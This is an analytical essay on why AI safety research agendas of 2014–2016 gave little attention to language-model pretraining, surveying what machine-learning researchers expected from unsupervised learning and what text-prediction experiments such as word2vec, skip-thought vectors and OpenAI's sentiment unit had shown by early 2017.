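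*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), a report for MIRI, defended step 3 when language models were already in wide use. It argued that tasks like novel science are defined by their outcomes and require a system to get past new and varied obstacles, so an AI that succeeds at them will be well described as taking actions to achieve goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) had restated MIRI's theoretical agenda as a set of problems in understanding how an agent could reason well about a world that contains it, without reference to a training method. A defender can take this omission as a sign that the problems never depended on how a system was trained, while a critic can conclude that the agent frame still held firmly in the year GPT-2 appeared.

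People who know MIRI's work also disagree about its purpose. The post *Modeling versus Implementation* says that MIRI intended to use Bayesian decision theory to build "principled glass-box agents", whose workings their makers can inspect. A commenter who had co-written a paper on how the research might prove useful replied that this was wrong. The commenter said that MIRI's immediate aim was to become less confused about the basic concepts, and that it wanted a reliable agent design the way a high-school physics student might want to build rockets someday. Only two of the routes to usefulness in that paper involved building agents.

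Some history supports the glass-box account. Around 2006, MIRI said on its website that it was seeking funds for a project to create a self-improving AI. A group that plans to build its own AI doesn't need to predict other people's methods in detail, so on this account too the agendas were not forecasts. But such a plan makes sense only if nobody else is likely to build one first by a cruder method, so it still depends on a forecast, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

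*Concrete Problems* makes a milder version of the same defence when it cautions that RL and supervised learning were only illustrations. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, has been less willing to accept the defence from MIRI. In a 2022 discussion with Soares, he argued that anyone who says language models are not the kind of AI to worry about should count each advance in language models as evidence against their view. Soares answered "maybe somewhat". He said he was losing a little ground every day to people with more specific predictions, but not much, because his view had never ruled out such advances.

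### How the explanations fit together

The limited-evidence and ignored-evidence explanations contradict each other only if they are about the same people and the same evidence, so each could be true of a different group. The experiments of 2016 may have been too weak to persuade the machine-learning researchers behind *Concrete Problems*, while MIRI had theoretical reasons, which most of the field lacked, to think about prediction.

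The agent frame is compatible with either explanation. It could explain why researchers ignored good evidence. If the evidence was poor, the frame may have made no difference in 2016, but it would still have slowed their response to better evidence later.

The assumption that every advanced AI would be an agent is also compatible with the different-purpose explanation, although people tend to present the two as rivals. An author can sincerely look for problems that every advanced AI will raise while picturing every such AI as an agent. The different-purpose explanation conflicts more directly with the ignored-evidence explanation, because someone who is not making a forecast has less reason to look for signs of which method will win.

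Five questions separate the explanations:

| Question | One possible answer, and what it supports | Another possible answer, and what it supports |
|---|---|---|
| What did machine-learning experts expect from prediction in 2014–2016? | Very little: limited evidence | Several leading researchers expected a lot and said so: ignored evidence |
| What had experiments with text prediction shown by early 2017? | Odd prose and small gains on narrow tasks: limited evidence | Networks learning useful things that nobody had taught them: ignored evidence |
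| What did MIRI's theory imply about a very good predictor? | That it would be highly capable by itself: ignored evidence | That it was one part of an agent: agent frame |
| Did anyone in AI safety come close to describing such systems? | Hardly anyone: limited evidence or agent frame | Several people did: ignored evidence |
| Is pretraining still what matters most? | No, the most capable systems again learn from reward to pursue goals: different purpose | Yes, most of their ability still comes from predicting data: the omission was a serious one, whatever its cause |

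The last question differs from the others because it depends on events after 2016. If RL has become central again, the agendas may have aged well, but that would not show that there were good reasons in 2016 for leaving pretraining out.

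## What machine-learning researchers expected from unsupervised learning in 2014–2016

Several of the best-known researchers in machine learning said in 2014–2016 that AI would have to do most of its learning without labels. They expected it to learn more from video than from text, but they did not yet have a method that worked. Unsupervised pretraining had been popular earlier, but most of the field had dropped it.

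### How labels displaced unsupervised pretraining

Networks with many layers fell out of favour in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer at the University of Toronto and later also at Google, gave two reasons in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk summary. Researchers could not get enough labelled data to train millions of parameters, and had trouble finding good values for those parameters.

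From 2006, Hinton's group and a few others avoided both problems by training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The first layer learned features from which it could reconstruct its input, the next layer did the same with those features, and so on. The researchers then added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on a smaller set of labelled examples. OpenAI later followed the same outline with GPT-1, but trained all the layers together, and trained them to predict text instead of reconstructing the input.

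LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in a *Nature* review of deep learning that unsupervised pretraining had worked very well for recognising handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians, especially when labels were scarce. In 2009 a speech-recognition system that used it broke records on a standard test, and by 2012 versions of that system were running on Android phones. But once deep learning had recovered its reputation, researchers found that they needed unsupervised pretraining only for small datasets.

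The result that did most to change their minds came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a Toronto team that included Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million of them. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of test images. The next-best team's error rate was 26.1%, according to results LeCun showed in *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February 2016. By 2014 the winning network's error rate was 6.6%. Both winning networks used purely supervised learning.

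In a later interview that VoiceTube hosts, Hinton recalled that he had long blamed the disappointments of the 1990s on the need for labels and thought unsupervised learning was the remedy. He said the problem was in fact "just a question of scale". In 2014 this seemed to favour labels, but it could also have suggested that other old methods with weak results, such as text prediction, might improve a great deal with more data and faster computers.

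Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, thought the field had come to prefer supervised learning much earlier. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he objected that his own group had largely replaced its unsupervised recurrent networks with supervised ones in the 1990s. A sceptic in 2015 could therefore point to two occasions when researchers had benefited from unsupervised pretraining and then turned to supervised learning.

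### A long-term forecast and a lost bet

In their review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that unsupervised learning had helped to revive deep learning but that supervised learning had since overshadowed it. They still expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term", because people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without being told the name of every object.

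The forecast is three sentences long and cites eight works on unsupervised learning. These cover methods such as Boltzmann machines and autoencoders, and none is about a language model. LeCun had already said that he liked the idea of Boltzmann machines but that it "doesn't scale well" (FastML, *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*).

LeCun and colleagues discussed next-word prediction in a separate section on language. They explained that a network trained to predict the next word in news stories learns similar representations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and for Sweden and Norway, without being told what the words mean. They added that recurrent networks had become very good at predicting the next character or word, "but they can also be used for more complex tasks" such as translation. The review therefore contained both a forecast that unsupervised learning would become important and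 an example of it already working on text, but LeCun and colleagues did not connect the two.

Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, was more optimistic about timing. He made a bet with his colleague Jitendra Malik about R-CNN, then a leading program for finding objects in photographs, which started from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, Malik would owe Efros one gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method equalled R-CNN on a standard test without any extra human labels for pretraining.

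Efros worked on the problem himself. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to work out how two patches of a photograph were positioned relative to each other, which is hard to do without recognising objects and their parts. R-CNN did much better when it started from this network than when it started from random parameters. But pretraining on labelled images still worked better, so Efros appears to have lost the bet. Wang (2017) trained a network on objects found in hundreds of thousands of videos and scored 63.2% on one version of the test, compared with 67.3% after pretraining on ImageNet. Goyal (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, mentioned the gelato bet and wrote that the hope of overtaking supervised pretraining was still unfulfilled.

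The bet supports the limited-evidence explanation, because in mid-2016 supervised learning still outperformed unsupervised learning in computer vision, the field that had made deep learning famous. It is weaker evidence about text. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels learned features that were useful for many other visual tasks. Language arguably had no equivalent dataset, so unsupervised learning from text had a weaker supervised alternative to beat.

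### LeCun's cake

In his Paris lecture of February 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. The comparison became famous after he repeated it that December at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as Synced reported.

The proportions come from a rough count of how much information the machine has to predict from each sample. The last column of the table gives a worked example for each kind of learning.

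| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | LeCun's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | A reward, once in a while | A few bits for some samples | A win or loss at Go: at most 1 bit per game |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample | One of 1,000 ImageNet categories: about 10 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits per sample | The next colour video frame of 256 × 256 pixels: about 1.6 million bits, uncompressed |

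LeCun's principle was that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can be. In *L'apprentissage Profond* he argued that only unsupervised learning could provide enough information to train networks with billions of parameters, since labelling would take too much effort and reinforcement learning too many trials. This was a very good forecast of what very large networks would need. Three years later, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from unlabelled text.

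However, the count also favours video over text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, so a passage of 500 tokens carries fewer than 8,000, which is within LeCun's range for labels. One second of the video in the table, at 25 frames a second, has as many raw bits as about 2.5 million tokens. But most of the video's bits describe details like the exact texture of a wall, while a large share of the bits in text describe things people thought worth writing down. LeCun called the millions of bits "unreliable" in a later version of the slide, but he kept using video frame prediction as his main example.

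He also acknowledged that the method did not work yet. In the Paris lecture he said that "we don't know how to do unsupervised learning" or even how to formulate it. The difficulty was that the world is unpredictable, so a network trained to predict video produced a blurry average of the possible outcomes.

A single pixel shows why. Suppose it is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1), and training penalises the square of the error. A network that guesses black has an expected penalty of 1/2, and so does one that guesses white. A network that guesses grey does better:

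$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0-\tfrac{1}{2})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\tfrac{1}{2})^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Grey is the best guess even though the pixel will never be grey, and when this happens across a whole frame, the prediction is blurry.

Text largely avoids this problem. If the next word could be "left" or "right", a language model can give each a probability of 1/2 instead of predicting something halfway between them. It can do this because its vocabulary is small enough to list in full, unlike the set of possible video frames. In the same lecture, LeCun covered networks that predict words from their neighbours, but, like the *Nature* review, he put them under natural language rather than unsupervised learning. In 2019, according to Synced, he acknowledged that self-supervised learning still did not work very well on video, but predicted that it would bring the next revolution in AI.

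LeCun's estimates of timing in 2016 were loose. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, the abstract of a summer-school lecture, he described learning about the physical world from unannotated data as the challenge "for the next decade". A seminar abstract posted that November (Payne 2016, *Yann LeCun*) gives the timing as "the next several years" and the raw data as "video or text". This is a rare example from 2016 of text being given the same weight as video.

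### Hinton's count of synapses and seconds

Hinton had made a similar argument from biology while answering questions on Reddit in November 2014. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reported on the session a month later, and tanyuexi (2016), in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, copied out many of the answers. The argument has four steps:

1. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. If learning can adjust the strength of each one, the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
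2. A person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. (That is 32 years, and a life of 80 years is of the same order.)
3. To settle the values of that many parameters, experience has to supply a similar number of constraints, or about 10<sup>14</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup> every second.
4. Only perception, including the sense of one's own body, supplies so many. Most learning must therefore be unsupervised.

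Labels fall far short of this rate, and rewards are even rarer than labels. A child who heard one 10-bit label every second of its life would collect 10<sup>10</sup> bits, a ten-thousandth of what the argument requires.

The third step is the weakest. A network can work well even if its data leaves many parameters undetermined, and Hinton seems to have thought this was true of the brain. In the same session he suggested that noise in the brain's neurons helps it cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences. The argument also omits anything evolution builds into the brain before birth. It is still a strong case that labels and rewards are too scarce to teach a brain most of what it knows, but the figure of 10<sup>5</sup> constraints a second is only illustrative.

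This reasoning applies to artificial networks more easily than Hinton's discussion of perception suggests. Nobody could have labelled enough examples to train a model the size of GPT-3, but its training text already contained the answers. Hinton did not mention text in this argument, however. He also told the same audience that he had left RL out of his online course but would now have to include it because it was working so well.

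### What LeCun told safety researchers

LeCun made this case to an audience full of safety researchers in January 2017, at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI 2017 conference in Asilomar, California (*FLI January 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists his talk on the morning of 7 January, and the institute holds his slides, *A Path to AI*. Mallah had written his map of safety research for the same conference.

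Contributors to all three agendas attended the conference. Conn names Soares, Yudkowsky and Taylor of MIRI, and Amodei, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt from *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and Soares were on a panel about technical research agendas that afternoon. They may not have heard LeCun speak, and the last agenda was already six months old. But LeCun had made the same case in Paris in February 2016, before either of that year's agendas appeared, and the *Nature* review and Hinton's argument were older still.

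In *A Path to AI*, LeCun said that machines lacked common sense and that predictive learning was "the missing link". He defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, including missing segments of text. One of his examples was a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase, the kind of puzzle on which Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 two years later. He also quoted Hinton's argument about synapses, which he said Hinton had been making since the late 1970s.

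The system LeCun proposed was very different from GPT-2. He described an agent that perceives the world, acts on it and tries to minimise a long-term cost. The agent uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each possible action, then takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The simulator would learn from video. To avoid blurry predictions, LeCun favoured generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated video from real video. Blur is easy to detect, so the predictor has to produce one plausible future instead of blending several. He called these networks "extremely promising" but said that video prediction was far from solved.

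LeCun also planned to make the agent safe by giving it an objective with a fixed part that worked like an instinct and a part that learned what its human trainers valued. He noted that for once he agreed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor prominent in AI safety.

A safety researcher who accepted all of this would have pictured an agent with an objective and a good model of its surroundings, which is close to what the agendas already described. Taylor and colleagues had already proposed learning descriptions of the world by predicting future observations. So the leading public advocate of prediction gave safety researchers a good reason to study learned world models more closely, but little reason to expect a system that only predicted text. This advocate also described an agent, which suggests that the agent frame was not peculiar to AI safety.

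### The prestige of reinforcement learning

RL had results that LeCun could not match with unsupervised learning, which could offer only a few blurry frames of video. From 2013, DeepMind built a single system that could learn to play any of a suite of Atari games. As Hinton told his Reddit audience, its only input was the screen and the changes in score. No earlier success with labels was as general, since an image classifier only classified images. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, which many had thought was still years out of reach. RL thus gave researchers a working example of how a machine might acquire many skills.

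RL researchers also had an answer to LeCun's count. Synced reported that DeepMind's researchers replied to his cake with a picture of one covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can have many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and explained a technique for learning from failed attempts. If a robot pushes a block to the wrong place, the technique treats that place as the goal. The attempt then counts as a success, so the robot learns something from every trial.

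LeCun's laboratory also did RL, and won a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game *Doom*. In *A Path to AI*, he complained that RL without a model of the world "doesn't really work in the real world". Safety researchers mostly focused on RL, following its successes. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), an Oxford research centre, reported that Owain Evans presented work at the Asilomar meeting on safety "in a reinforcement learning context".

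Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI according to Roytburg (2025), later called the turn to Atari games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared in. He told Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that for two to four years everyone was doing RL on games. He said he had been suspicious of this at the time because he did not see how games would lead to a system that could do an accountant's job.

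Karpathy's own alternative was also an RL agent. For OpenAI's Universe project, he worked on a program that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks this was "way too early", because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward and so has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which already has useful representations of what is on the screen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that researchers had tried to build agents too soon, though he thought such efforts could still make a lot of progress before they stalled.

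Patel said the RL pioneer Richard Sutton took the opposing view: animals have to make sense of the world from scratch, without labels or text, so perhaps a machine should too. Karpathy replied that animals do not start from scratch. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth because evolution has built in the ability. He called pretraining a "crappy" but practical substitute for evolution. Patel pointed out that about three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every synapse. Learning still has to determine what the genes do not, so Hinton's argument still has some merit.

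Karpathy thinks that agents needed pretraining first, which is compatible with RL being important later. He is judging in hindsight, and did not claim to have known in 2016 that text prediction would provide what agents lacked. He doubted the fashion for games and worked at one of the leading laboratories, but still chose to train an agent by reward. It is hard to blame safety researchers for missing an alternative that he did not see either.

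### How far expert opinion supports each explanation

The ignored-evidence explanation is right about whether prediction would matter. Three of the field's leading researchers had said in *Nature* that it would, over a year before *Concrete Problems*, and LeCun had explained why in detail by February 2016. This evidence counts most against MIRI's second agenda. MIRI assumed there that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and LeCun was calling unsupervised learning the challenge of the next ten, so MIRI had good reason to give learned predictive models more than part of one topic. The omission is easier to excuse in the 2014 agenda, which came out before the *Nature* review and at about the same time as Hinton's Reddit session.

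The limited-evidence explanation is stronger on the questions of what kind of prediction would matter and when. Hardly any of these experts singled out text, and LeCun expected prediction to be one component of an agent. Their views were also of little use for predicting timing. Efros had lost his bet, and Hinton had been making his argument since the 1970s, so no one could infer from it what would happen by 2020. These experts were also just a few eminent people who had championed unsupervised learning for years, and equally eminent researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley preferred RL.

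Expert opinion in 2016 was therefore reason enough for a safety agenda to include a substantial section on systems that learn by predicting their observations, but not to forecast large language models. Any grounds for that forecast would have had to come from the experiments on text.

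## What experiments with text prediction had shown by early 2017

By July 2016, when MIRI published the last of the three agendas, networks that predicted text had learned useful things about words and sentences, and larger networks predicted better. Nobody had yet built one that could do a new task on request. Two of the most suggestive results, on translation and on the sentiment of product reviews, came out over the next nine months.

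### Learning from neighbouring words and sentences

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions of word2vec, a method developed at Google that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. One version predicts a word from the four words on either side of it, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. The team left out the hidden layer of an ordinary neural network because a simpler model could learn from far more text. Their largest runs used about 6 billion tokens of Google News.

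The vectors captured relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a result whose nearest word is "smallest". The same arithmetic with Paris, France and Italy gives Rome. On a test of almost 20,000 such questions, the best vectors gave exactly the right word 65.6% of the time. Some of the mistakes were odd. With copper and its symbol Cu as the example, one set of vectors gave "plutonium" as the match for uranium, instead of U.

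Mikolov and colleagues also used a version of the test limited to common words to measure the effect of scale. With 24 million words of text and vectors of 50 numbers per word, accuracy was 13.4%. Using about 33 times as much text raised it to 23.2%, using vectors 12 times as long raised it to 24.0%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%. They concluded that text and vector size had to grow together. The Chinchilla paper gave much the same advice for language models nine years later.

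Giving each word its own vector does not capture word order. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) noted that the meanings of "Canada" and "Air" cannot easily be combined to get "Air Canada". *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) therefore moved from words to sentences, training a network to generate the sentences before and after a given sentence from a novel. Training took about two weeks on 11,038 books, or just under a billion words. OpenAI later trained GPT-1 on text from the same collection.

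Kiros and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything general by freezing it and training only a simple linear model on its output for each of eight tasks. The combination beat every entry in a 2014 competition to judge how closely two sentences are related. On most of the classification tasks, it did about as well as word-counting methods and worse than networks trained for the task. On film reviews, for example, it scored 76.5%, while a word-counting method scored 79.4% and the best specialised network 83.1%.

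The system captured meaning only shallowly. People rated the relatedness of the test sentences "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" at 2.6 out of 5, while the system rated it at 4.4. When the researchers had the network write a story, the result read like a novel, "albeit a nonsensical one".

### Pretraining for a particular task

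Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used prediction as a first stage and then trained the whole network further on labelled examples, as OpenAI did with GPT-1 three years later. They pretrained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual recurrent networks of the time, either to predict the next word or to read a whole passage and then reproduce it from memory. The table gives the error rates when the pretraining used no outside text.

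| Task | No pretraining | Next-word prediction | Reproducing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB): favourable or not | 13.5% | 7.64% | 7.24% |
| One-sentence film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Sorting messages by newsgroup | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

(Dai and Le's text gives 8.98%, not 7.64%, for next-word prediction on the long reviews.)

Pretraining helped considerably with long documents but not with single sentences. Predicting the next word had no clear advantage over training a network to reproduce its input. Dai and Le suggested that next-word prediction might teach a network to look only a few words ahead, which is roughly the opposite of the current view.

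"Semi-supervised Sequence Learning" (2015) got its most encouraging result by adding unlabelled text. When a network trained to reproduce its input also learned from 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews, its error in classifying Rotten Tomatoes reviews fell to 16.7%. Other researchers had labelled more than 200,000 extra phrases for the same task, and only one of their methods did better. A reader in 2015 could conclude that unlabelled text was a cheap substitute for labels, but the paper gave much less reason to single out next-word prediction as the way to use it.

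The case for next-word prediction was stronger by November 2016, four months after the last agenda. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Ramachandran, Liu and Le, 2016) applied it to English-to-German translation. A translation network of that period had one part that processed the English and another that produced the German. The researchers pretrained each part as a language model on more than a billion tokens of news in its language, then fine-tuned the whole network on about 4 million translated sentences.

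The pretrained network scored 24.0 on BLEU, compared with 21.3 without pretraining and 22.7 for the best earlier single system. When Ramachandran and colleagues used only a fifth of the translated sentences, the advantage of pretraining grew from 2.0 points to 3.8. Pretraining only on the text of the translated sentences brought no benefit, so the gain depended on the extra text. On summarising news articles, the network only matched an earlier system's automatic scores. But when a human judge compared summaries of 200 articles, the pretrained network's summary was rated higher 83 times and the other network's 29 times, with 88 ties.

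Speech researchers had already tried unsupervised pretraining and dropped it, but Ramachandran and colleagues suspected that the older method had set networks too easy a task, reconstructing their own input. Predicting the next word is harder, so a network may have to learn more to do it. They still described studies like theirs as rare in a revised version of the paper that cites work from April 2017.

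### Perplexity and the effect of size

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, set out to improve prediction itself. They measured it by perplexity, which turns the average loss into a number of equally likely options. If *L* is the loss in bits per word,

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L}$$

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits per word, so a loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4. In February 2016, "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" reported that its best single network reached a perplexity of 30.0 on sentences it had not seen. On average, the network's predictions of the next word were as uncertain as an even choice among 30 words, out of a vocabulary of nearly 800,000.

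They used the One Billion Word Benchmark, which Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). Much of the earlier work used the Penn Treebank, which is a thousand times smaller and on which the main difficulty is to stop a network memorising its training text. Experiments on so little text could hardly have shown how much a larger network gains from more text.

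| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences | 1.76 billion | 67.6 | 6.08 |
| Best earlier single model | 20 billion | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| LSTM with 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 | 5.76 |
| LSTM with 1,024 units | 0.82 billion | 48.2 | 5.59 |
| LSTM with 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 | 5.45 |
| Best single LSTM (two layers of 8,192 units) | 1.04 billion | 30.0 | 4.91 |

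The parameter counts of the three small LSTMs barely differ because nearly all their parameters store vectors for the huge vocabulary, so the number of units is a better guide to how much a network can keep track of. Each doubling of units lowered the loss by 2 to 3 percent. The best network also differed in other ways, so size alone does not explain its lead.

Jozefowicz and colleagues found that, "unsurprisingly, size matters". Their best networks were the largest that would fit in a graphics processor's memory, and the best results took three weeks of training on 32 processors. They lowered the record perplexity from 41.0 to 23.7 by averaging ten networks with an older kind of model. They believed that a very good language model would need to be large and trained on a lot of text, which they noted was plentiful on the web. They also thought that language models acquire knowledge from their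 training text, citing networks trained on film subtitles that could answer simple questions about people and the colours of objects.

The best models wrote fluent sentences with unreliable facts. One sentence began "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach", although Hever Castle is inland, in England. The One Billion Word Benchmark presents its sentences in shuffled order, so a network trained on it could not learn how one sentence leads to the next.

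The contributors to *Concrete Problems* were better placed to know this paper than any of the others, because it came from Google Brain, where three of the six worked, and appeared four months before theirs. But Jozefowicz and colleagues justified their work mainly by its value for understanding language and for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, and did not claim that better prediction would lead to general intelligence.

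### The sentiment unit

The nearest later result came from OpenAI in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character. Training on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes, took about a month on four graphics processors. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. When trained on a dozen labelled sentences, it could match some older systems, and with a few hundred it beat them all.

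Radford and colleagues then found that a single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. On the long IMDB reviews, that unit alone gave the right answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, and complaints with a few positive sentences when they fixed it at a negative one.

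This was surprising because the network was trained only to predict the next byte, on reviews that were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Radford and colleagues wrote that it had not been clear whether such a low-level task could produce high-level concepts. They called it an "open question" why the network represented sentiment so precisely. Their best guess was that knowing a reviewer's opinion greatly helps to predict the reviewer's words.

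In 2015, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li looked inside LSTMs that predicted text and found units that tracked the position in a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. Radford and colleagues called their sentiment unit "just a scaled up example" of this. In hindsight, the step from detecting quotations to detecting opinions was important because it suggested that better predictors would learn more abstract things, but readers in mid-2016 had seen only the earlier result.

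The network also had clear limits. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point, to 95.2%, as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. A simple classifier that counts short phrases did slightly better. The network did worse than skip-thought vectors at judging how related two picture captions are, presumably because the product reviews it was trained on contain few sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". Radford and colleagues recommended larger and better networks and a wider mix of text, and GPT-2 later took much the same approach.

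### What nobody had tested

In almost all of these experiments, a person still had to collect labelled examples of the task and train something on them. Word2vec was a partial exception, since its vectors could be used to answer analogy questions without any such training. Mikolov and colleagues found that using ten examples of a relationship instead of one improved accuracy by about ten percentage points. This looks like a distant precursor of the worked examples in GPT-3's prompts, although the researchers added and subtracted the vectors themselves. None of these networks carried out a new task from a description of it.

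The evidence about size was also thin. Results from three LSTMs over a fourfold size range suggested a trend but couldn't show how far it would continue. In the scaling laws paper that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the largest model had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest. Researchers in 2016 also had no evidence linking a given fall in perplexity to a new ability. They could reasonably expect a model with a perplexity of 20 to improve speech recognition without knowing whether it could do arithmetic.

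Experiments with text prediction had hardly tested reasoning. The closest was probably a Microsoft challenge to choose the missing word in each of 1,040 sentences from five plausible options. In 2013 the best combination of models got 58.9% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Choosing the right word takes some common sense, but much of the models' success may have come from learning which words tend to appear together.

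### What Amodei and Sutskever say they believed

A few researchers say they drew bolder conclusions at the time. One is Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems*. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he still holds the hypothesis he had "all the way back in 2017", when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the hypothesis lists seven things that matter, including computation, the amount of data, and the data's quality and distribution.

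Amodei gave this account about nine years later, and it gives only a rough date for the document. He also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, which would mean mid-2018. On either date he wrote it after *Concrete Problems*, so it doesn't show what he believed in June 2016. He added that it "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". That fits his background, since he told a16z's *Improving AI* that he had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, then spent a year at Google Brain before joining OpenAI. Someone could learn from speech recognition that bigger networks and more data work better, and still have no particular reason to bet on predicting text.

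Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expressed a strong belief in scale closer to the time. O'Reilly's interview *Ilya Sutskever* describes him as a research scientist at Google, so it must reflect his views from around 2015 or earlier. He said his doctoral work had taught him that anyone who trains a big enough network, with many layers and plenty of data, will "almost necessarily succeed". But this claim applies to any deep network with enough data, including the ones that learned from labelled photographs.

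Sutskever made the argument about text explicitly in March 2023, after results had borne it out. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, he said that a large network trained to predict the next word of internet text is learning "a world model". In a talk the next month, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he began his case for neural networks by saying that the brain has a very large number of neurons, which artificial neurons resemble "if you squint". That reasoning was available in 2016, but it supports large networks of every kind, not just those trained to predict text.

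Sutskever's record suggests that he took text more seriously than most. He had published on generating text with recurrent networks in 2011, and he co-wrote the second word2vec paper and the sentiment paper. So at least one leading researcher believed in scale and kept working on text. Yet even he later dated the "age of scaling" from 2020 and called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel introduced Amodei as "one of the very few people" who had seen scaling coming for years. If that is right, most well-informed people saw the same experiments and did not conclude that scaling was coming.

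### How likely text prediction looked in 2016

In July 2016, a reasonable estimate of the chance that predicting text would become the main source of general ability in AI within ten years would have been about one in ten. This comes from multiplying two probabilities. The first is the chance that prediction from unlabelled data of some kind, rather than labels or reward, would supply most of that ability. Several eminent researchers expected this eventually, but they had no method that worked and the best recent results came from rival approaches, so one in three seems fair. The second is the chance that the data would be mainly text if prediction won. LeCun, the best-known advocate of prediction, expected video, but prediction already worked on text, so between one in four and one in three is reasonable.

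This estimate is rough, and hindsight probably makes it too high. A sceptic who gave most weight to AlphaGo and the nonsense text networks wrote could have defended 3%. Someone who shared Sutskever's confidence in scale and had studied the perplexity results might have said 20%. The sentiment unit would have justified a higher estimate in April 2017, perhaps 15%.

At a probability of one in ten, the limited-evidence explanation is right that nobody should have predicted large language models, but the chance was still high enough to plan for. MIRI's second agenda had eight topics, so space proportional to that probability would have been most of one topic. Less space could be justified, since several of the eight topics would matter for any capable system, but leaving the possibility out entirely is hard to justify. *Concrete Problems* covered five problems and used its examples only as illustrations,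 so a page on what might go wrong with a large text predictor would have been enough there.

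## Prediction and compression in MIRI's theory

MIRI's researchers also had a theoretical reason to take prediction seriously. Their theory starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that can find any computable pattern in its data without labels or reward. The ignored-evidence explanation relies heavily on this reason.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

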